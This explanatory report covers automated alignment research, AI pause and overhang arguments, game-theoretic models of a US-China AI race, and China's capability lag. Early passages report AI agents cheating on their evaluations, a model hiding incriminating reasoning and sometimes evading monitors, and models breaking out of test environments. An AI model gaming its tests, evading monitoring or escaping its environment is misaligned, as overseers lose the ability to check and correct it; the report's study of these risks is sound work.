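Nobody has measured how quickly safety work lowers the risk from superintelligence, but researchers can measure progress on particular faults in existing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten such faults, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. Anthropic employed or funded the researchers.

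Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose its next attempt. A separate program scored the methods and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the best method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

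For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could learn from failed attempts and because their result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

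Developers who automate alignment research would eventually have to use existing models to align more capable successors. To try this on a small scale, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training examples for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 percent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent.

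The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The improvements were partial, and in some runs meant to stop the model from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, the agents closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, and may have missed other cases. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some serious faults may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow.

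In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute doubt that a large volume of automated alignment research would be enough to ensure safety. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Someone would have to infer from tests on a contained system how it would behave once it could do serious harm. Experiments eventually corrected nineteenth-century physicists' mistaken belief that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but people who wrongly judged a superintelligence safe might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

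AI agents may also make mistakes that are harder to spot than human ones. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model also share blind spots. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the system passes all three once in a thousand times. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, it passes all three one time in ten, and adding more tests with that flaw does not help. A hundred times as much research could then increase confidence without reducing the risk.

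Developers' experience in 2026 has been mixed. In September, after that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Meta's models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is fast improvement if an outside test would find the same. But developers give more capable models longer tasks and more access, so models that misbehave less often may still do more damage.

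The written reasoning of OpenAI's models has become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes escape detection. The company says these findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

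Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that some safety experts worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend Astra's design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

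By OpenAI's own measures, its newest model behaves better than the last one but is harder to check. If both trends continue, developers will have less evidence about whether good behaviour is genuine. A slowdown that only postponed releases would not help with this, but common rules to keep models' reasoning readable might.

### Overhang

If chips and methods accumulate during a pause, AI capabilities can jump suddenly when it ends. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people would also miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

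Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips available for training and the efficiency of training methods both double every year. Developers can then use four times as much effective compute each year. If superintelligence needs 64 times today's amount, it is three years away. A two-year pause starting now would have these effects:

| What stops for two years | Years until superintelligence | Jump possible when the pause ends |
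|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | None |
| Large training runs | 3 | 16-fold |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 4 | 4-fold |
| Training runs, growth in chips and research on methods | 5 | None |

Pausing only training gains no time in this example, and it replaces two fourfold steps with one sixteenfold jump. The real effect would probably be milder, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, and researchers can discover some methods only by training large models.

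The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes research limits and an optional cap on chip production, which together would avoid much of the problem. Governments could also end a pause gradually, raising the limit in small steps and testing the new systems after each one. That would bring the stored chips into use without a sudden jump, but only while governments could still enforce the limit.

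### Whether a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), published six months after the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. She thinks governments will probably never establish a global pause that achieves its advocates' goals. She also expects that the institutions needed to enforce such a pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. She considers either objection enough to reject a pause.

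In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a critic suggested that a limited pause could be a stopgap that made stronger international regulation possible. Belrose replied that nobody can assume a limited pause would lead to a global one, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if it didn't. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the same debate, mentions a pause lasting only until a country has set up a regulator. Such a pause would have a clear end and need less power to enforce, but would leave less time for alignment research.

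The illustrative calculation can include both the chance that a rival evades the limits and the chance that the enforcers seize power. If enforcement stopped every rival, a ten-year delay would reduce total risk unless enforcement had more than about a 15 percent chance of leading to permanent dictatorship, counting dictatorship as equal to extinction. If a careless rival still had a 30 percent chance of building superintelligence first, that threshold would fall to about 8 percent. Belrose's objections therefore hold against a pause that governments cannot enforce, or can enforce only by dangerous means. They are less convincing as a case against all pauses, because in this example a pause with a moderate chance of failure would still make people safer.

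A pause can also do political damage. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. If campaigners call for a pause, governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows, people may also dismiss later warnings. A badly designed law could make companies put effort into paperwork without reducing the danger. But governments that never discuss a pause will be poorly prepared if they need one.

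### Pausing early or late

Researchers may learn little during an early pause because they cannot yet study the systems that matter most. McAleese expects alignment work to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, since researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the right kind of model. Many experiments depend on the design of the system, although some alignment work does not.

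Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models how the pace of safety work changes once AGI exists. Progress is moderate until then. Once AGI exists, researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help them, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". He assumes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, back at its earlier pace for several years, and very slow after that. His advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly depends heavily on the windfall, which is assumed rather than measured.

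The claim that safety research needs more advanced models was stronger in 2023. The models of 2026 can act for long periods without supervision, and some have broken out of their test environments, so researchers would have plenty to study if development stopped. The methods the agents developed in the study by Chen and colleagues also worked on larger models, but those were at most 4.7 times as large, and a superintelligence might differ from today's models in far more than size. Supporters of a halt can also argue that a system capable enough to provide the windfall might already be too dangerous to study.

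The length of a late pause could depend on test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers repeat a safety test as the system improves. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes a given test four times in five. Developers launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which works better on average than choosing a date in advance. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they don't help if developers ignore a failure.

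A month of delay would probably lower the risk more once AI does most AI research. In the illustrative calculation, safety work takes sixty months to halve the risk. One extra month at that pace would lower a 20 percent risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI made safety work ten times as fast, the same month would lower it by about 2.2 points. But if half of the work, such as checking results, still went at human speed, safety work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast, and the month would lower the risk by about 0.4 points. The advantage of pausing late therefore depends on how far people can trust the AI systems' research, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt its trustworthiness.

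A month's pause late in development is also harder to arrange. If AI also made capability research ten times as fast, a government that took a month to order a stop would act only after ten months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Slowing down earlier gains less safety per month, but it gives governments time to decide who can order a stop, which test results would require one and how other countries would confirm it. Without that preparation, officials planning a late pause might have to make these decisions within weeks.

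## When racing is in a state's interest

Even if a slower pace would make everyone safer, a government might still do better by racing, depending on what its rival does. Game theory studies such choices mathematically, using models that list each side's options and give every outcome a payoff, a number for how good it is for each side. Researchers have to assume these payoffs, so the models cannot predict what the United States or China will do, but they can show how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be, compared with losing the race, for holding back to be in a government's interest.

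### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents one of the simplest models. Two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. One of them will build AGI first and get a payoff A, and the other will get a payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, the danger this creates lowers both payoffs by c.

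Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. If c is 1, the countries can expect these average payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is cautious | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by accelerating whether or not China does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to be cautious would not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

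If c is 3, the payoffs become:

| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is cautious | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Accelerating is now in a country's interest only if the other accelerates too. If both are cautious or both accelerate, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman meant this structure when they called the race a trust dilemma.

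The prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust game when the shared cost exceeds what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is 2 in this example. Dividing it by c gives the trust each country needs, which is the minimum probability it must assign to its rival being cautious. That probability is two-thirds if c is 3 and one-fifth if c is 10, so a greater shared danger makes restraint easier. It never guarantees restraint, because a country that is sure its rival will accelerate always does better by accelerating too. In this model, one accelerating country already creates the whole danger.

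Abraham and colleagues conclude that the US and Chinese governments will have reason to keep accelerating until both recognise the danger and each can check what the other is doing.

### How competition erodes safety

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which developers choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

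Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins, but if μ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Each team reduces its safety until a better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose

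s = μ / (e · n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If they know everything, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader has a safety level of only 20 percent, and the world faces an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

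| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more knowledge of capabilities make the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

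The risks in the table are so high partly because the model assumes that, at full enmity, a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. A team facing certain defeat would therefore accept any chance of disaster short of certainty. Few governments would knowingly judge losing the race to be as bad as extinction.

### A model in which losing control is worse than losing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) removes that restriction. It is a preprint, posted in May, and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The algebra is sound, so any bias would have to be in the assumptions.

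Two states each choose to race or to pause. Five quantities determine what they should do:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size; 0 means parity |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything) |
| C | The cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
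| σ | Technological uncertainty; the larger it is, the less a lead decides who wins |
| s | Safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control is worth −C to both states. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base this number on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so they do not measure how much danger racing adds.

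If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

When one state races and the other pauses, racing improves the first state's chance of winning as much as 0.15 of extra capability would. If the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, that chance rises from 50 to 82 percent.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let L be the state's own chance of losing if both make the same choice. The state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above its cooperation threshold:

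W/(1 − s) · (1 − e^(−B)) · L − 1

It pauses even while its rival races if C is above its unilateral threshold:

sW/(1 − s) · (e^B − 1) · L − 1

At parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and L is 0.5. The cooperation threshold is

(1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

and the unilateral threshold is

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

If C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust game. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

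C is easier to understand as a gamble. When the winner takes everything, a government facing certain defeat would accept up to a 1/(1 + C) risk of losing control in exchange for otherwise certain victory. That risk is about 39 percent when C is 1.6 and about 10 percent when C is 8.9. Governments willing to run more than a 39 percent risk would therefore race, and those unwilling to run even a 10 percent risk would pause.

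In between, the trust each state needs depends heavily on C. If C is 2, each must think the other at least 79 percent likely to pause, but if C is 4, 31 percent is enough.

The thresholds move when the other quantities change:

| Situation | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
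| Leader with a gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower with a gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Pausing becomes easier if losing would harm a state less or if luck matters more, because the state then gains less by racing. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

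A capability gap produces the fourth outcome, Subversion. If the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races whatever the leader does, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The chance of losing control is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

This supports part of the case for keeping a lead over China, since a comfortable lead makes the leader more willing to slow down. But it gives the follower more reason to cut corners, unless the follower also greatly fears losing control. With C at 4, the follower would pause too.

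In other models, too, the follower's behavior depends on the gap and on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, that bargain prevents a race only for gaps of certain sizes.

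### What counts as a pause

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that "pauses" can still win. If two equally advanced states both pause, each has an even chance of building superintelligence, with no risk. Pausing in this model therefore means building superintelligence more slowly and with perfect safety, rather than stopping. The model also assumes that enough care eliminates the danger, which supporters of a halt deny for today's methods.

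An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), comes closer to a real ban. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence, and if only one side builds, it is certain to finish first. Suppose that doom is d times as bad as victory is good, compared with a world without superintelligence. The race is then a trust game if the chance of doom is above

1 / (1 + d)

If a rival has really stopped and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to cancel the expected benefit of racing. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

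A ban changes the results of Roussel and colleagues considerably. At parity, with W = 1 and a 15 percent risk, a state that breaks the ban gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average. If a world without superintelligence is valued at 0.5, halfway between losing and winning, breaking the ban is worse than keeping it only if C is above 2.3. The ban therefore raises the cooperation threshold from 1.6 to 2.3.

More importantly, no value of C makes it worthwhile to stop while the rival races, because stopping would guarantee the rival's victory without reducing the 15 percent risk. Safe Harmony therefore no longer occurs, and a real moratorium would always depend on each side being confident that the other had stopped.

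That conclusion assumes that only the winner's AI can escape. Suppose instead that the loser also finishes its system, and that each system independently has a 15 percent chance of escaping. If both states race, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 28 percent. If one state stops while its rival keeps racing, the chance falls to 15 percent, and stopping is the better choice for that state if C is above about 2.8.

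Another problem is that the 15 percent figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Raising it to 30 percent would lower the cooperation threshold at parity from 1.6 to 0.6, as one would expect, but would raise the unilateral threshold from 8.9 to 21. If only the danger doubled, the thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.1. People can think racing is more dangerous than Roussel and colleagues assume without also thinking it is faster, and their case for pausing is then stronger than the formulas suggest.

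These models disagree mainly because they define restraint and disaster differently:

| Model | What restraint means | How disaster works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More safety at the cost of speed | At full enmity, no worse than a rival's success | Everyone cuts corners in a close race |
| Abraham and colleagues | Cautious development that may still win | Can be far worse than losing; one racing state creates all the danger | Prisoner's dilemma or trust game |
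| Roussel and colleagues | Slower development with no risk | Can be far worse than losing; depends on how the winner built its AI | One or both states may pause whatever the other does |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Building nothing | Can be far worse than losing; depends on the winner's AI | Prisoner's dilemma or, at higher risk, trust game |

### Different fears and repeated choices

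Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, but one state may fear losing control more than the other. Suppose the United States and China are at parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and that C is 5 for the United States and 1 for China. China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would pause if China did, but because China races, the United States races too.

If the United States had a C of 10, it would pause alone. China would then win 82 percent of the time, and the chance of losing control would fall only from 15 to about 12 percent.

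Leaders may also fear losing control less than their citizens do, especially if they hope superintelligence will extend their own lives, as a reader suggests in a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This is good evidence that concern grew, but it does not show that any government considers losing control several times as bad as losing the race. It also reveals little about what China's leaders think.

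Governments can also revise their choices during the race. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they benefit from weaker AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once.

In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 described earlier, suppose that in each round before AGI arrives, two cautious countries earn 1 each, two accelerating countries earn 0.5 each, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. The threat of punishment then keeps both countries cautious as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50 percent. Above that, a country gains by accelerating alone, because the race will probably end before its rival can punish it.

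Repeated choices can thus sustain restraint where a single choice would not, but only while AGI seems reasonably far off and each side can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds existential risk that accumulates over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

The analysis so far is limited to two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make pausing harder, as the earlier findings on the number of teams suggest. Each state also contains many competing interests. An American president who faces an election within four years may prefer a quick success to a pause that benefits the country later.

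### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When each team already knows its own capability, publishing everyone's can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on the circumstances. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, publishing lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. In the earlier table, where μ is 2, it raises the risk or leaves it about the same.

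*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why learning where they stand in a race can make two states either more careful or less. Both cut corners on safety if they learn that they are nearly level, but if they learn that they are far apart, the follower has little hope of winning and both can be careful.

Their model adds luck to the earlier one through decisiveness, which is 1/σ in the notation of Roussel and colleagues. In a highly decisive race, a slightly better performance almost guarantees victory. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if decisiveness is above 6, and safer if below. The values of σ used above, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5.

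Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, whatever the rivals know. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it put speed ahead of safety. If the path to superintelligence becomes similarly clear, the pressure to race will probably grow just as the threat of later punishment deters less.

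Other historical cases illustrate how what states know about their rivals' progress affects racing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

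These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and each could have other explanations. Sputnik is an especially weak parallel because a failed satellite launch did not endanger the whole world.

They also examine races in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety. When those precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each state chooses only 55 percent as much safety as before. Each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now affect only half of the danger. By contrast, in the example of a ban above, a second dangerous AI made stopping more attractive because it added to the total risk instead of splitting the same risk between two states.

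Abraham and colleagues want rivals to share information about whether they are holding back, which each side needs to know in a trust game. Armstrong and colleagues warn against sharing too much about how capable each rival is, because that knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. Inspectors could in principle report that a country was keeping to agreed limits without revealing how advanced its AI was. In practice, an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating might also reveal the AI's capabilities.

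## How close China is and whether it is racing

In these models, a government's best choice depends on how far ahead it is and what its rival is doing. Americans who describe a race with China often merge three claims that could each be true without the others: that Chinese developers are close behind, that they want to build superintelligence, and that the Chinese state is pushing them to build it first.

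### How far Chinese models trail

The most direct measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level on its Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Later measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters developers keep private. Chinese developers made most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, but this is an imperfect comparison of China with the United States, because Alibaba keeps some models closed and American companies release some open-weight ones. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists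 several others.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
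| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it may have slightly underrated them.

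AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that were unusually large advances in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 apparently did not match them when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well models could exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

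The lag also depends on how researchers define it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few months and two models rarely have the same score. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, and counting from GPT-5 gives more than eight. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores to estimate when American models reached 151.6 gives about seven. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with a range from 148 to 159.

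Epoch AI's four-month figure from May describes how recently American companies were where open-weight developers are now, not how long those developers would need to catch up. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that pace, an open-weight developer would need

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Most of the remaining biases make Chinese developers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, whose questions developers can see. That difference may partly reflect testers often running Chinese models through outside providers, which can make the models perform worse. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* also reports a caveat from Epoch AI that American companies keep some of their most advanced models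 unreleased.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a much smaller gap, with the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). But converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in released models, though the lag in what companies can actually do may be closer to a year.

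### Lags in chips and research

Chinese developers are further behind in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a follower used the same methods as the leader but had fewer chips, its lag in years would be

ln(leader's chips ÷ follower's chips) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

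With a tenth of the chips American developers have, Chinese developers would lag by about 20 months if effective compute grew fourfold a year, as in the earlier example of overhang, and by 12 months if it grew tenfold. The measured lag is shorter, so Chinese developers have probably used their chips more efficiently, copied American work, or both.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also suggest this. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI may have used more than a hundred times as much for Grok 4, released four months earlier, yet Grok 4 scored less than two points higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with far less compute, so the comparison exaggerates Moonshot's efficiency.

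Efficiency is also easier for a follower. By the time it trains a model, methods have improved, and it can avoid experiments that failed elsewhere. A developer at the frontier must run many experiments to find what works. A shortage of chips could therefore hold Chinese companies back more if they caught up than it does now.

A research lag is the time a Chinese company would need to discover for itself what an American company already knows. Caixin Global reports that China leads in publications, with 41 percent of top papers, but counting papers does not measure this lag because companies often keep their most valuable methods secret.

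### What Chinese companies and the Chinese state want

Some Chinese executives openly aim to build superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI.

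Wu was speaking to customers of a business that sells computing power, so he had a reason to predict enormous demand for it. American executives have similar reasons, and few people conclude that they are insincere. Alibaba had also committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That money would also pay for ordinary AI services, so it does not show how much Alibaba would spend on superintelligence.

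China's government emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry and public services. The plan sets a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it sets no date for building superintelligence.

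The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which benefits when the US government fears China. They compare the industry to earlier interest groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats. They also see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

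In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies that work on civilian applications and have little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon disagrees about some large Chinese technology companies, which it lists as linked to the military. But a company can have military customers without being part of a state project to build superintelligence.

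The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh is what Chinese leaders have said. Wu's roadmap is a Chinese source, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A 2017 state plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so the statement is weaker evidence of the Politburo's aims than the first translation suggests. China could also have a secret state programme that public documents don't mention.

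Beijing's treatment of American chips is harder to reconcile with an all-out race. It has left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which a government determined to build superintelligence before the United States would have little reason to do. It might expect a long contest and want to build up Chinese chipmakers first. That would still be competition, but it would not fit the American fear that China will use every month of a slowdown to get ahead.

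The public evidence that some Chinese companies want superintelligence is much stronger than the evidence that the state is racing to build it. The companies alone could use up the time gained by an American slowdown, but they would probably move faster if the government gave them chips, money and electricity to build superintelligence. The Cairo Review essay argues that Chinese officials know Americans see AGI as a route to a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what that means. If they come to share that belief, the Chinese state could start racing too.

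### How Chinese developers depend on American ones

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes fewer experiments because the stronger model's developer has already worked out how to produce good answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to the blog post *The AI Loophole*. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations and that the Trump administration threatened sanctions in 2026. DW also notes that AI companies everywhere use distillation to some extent.

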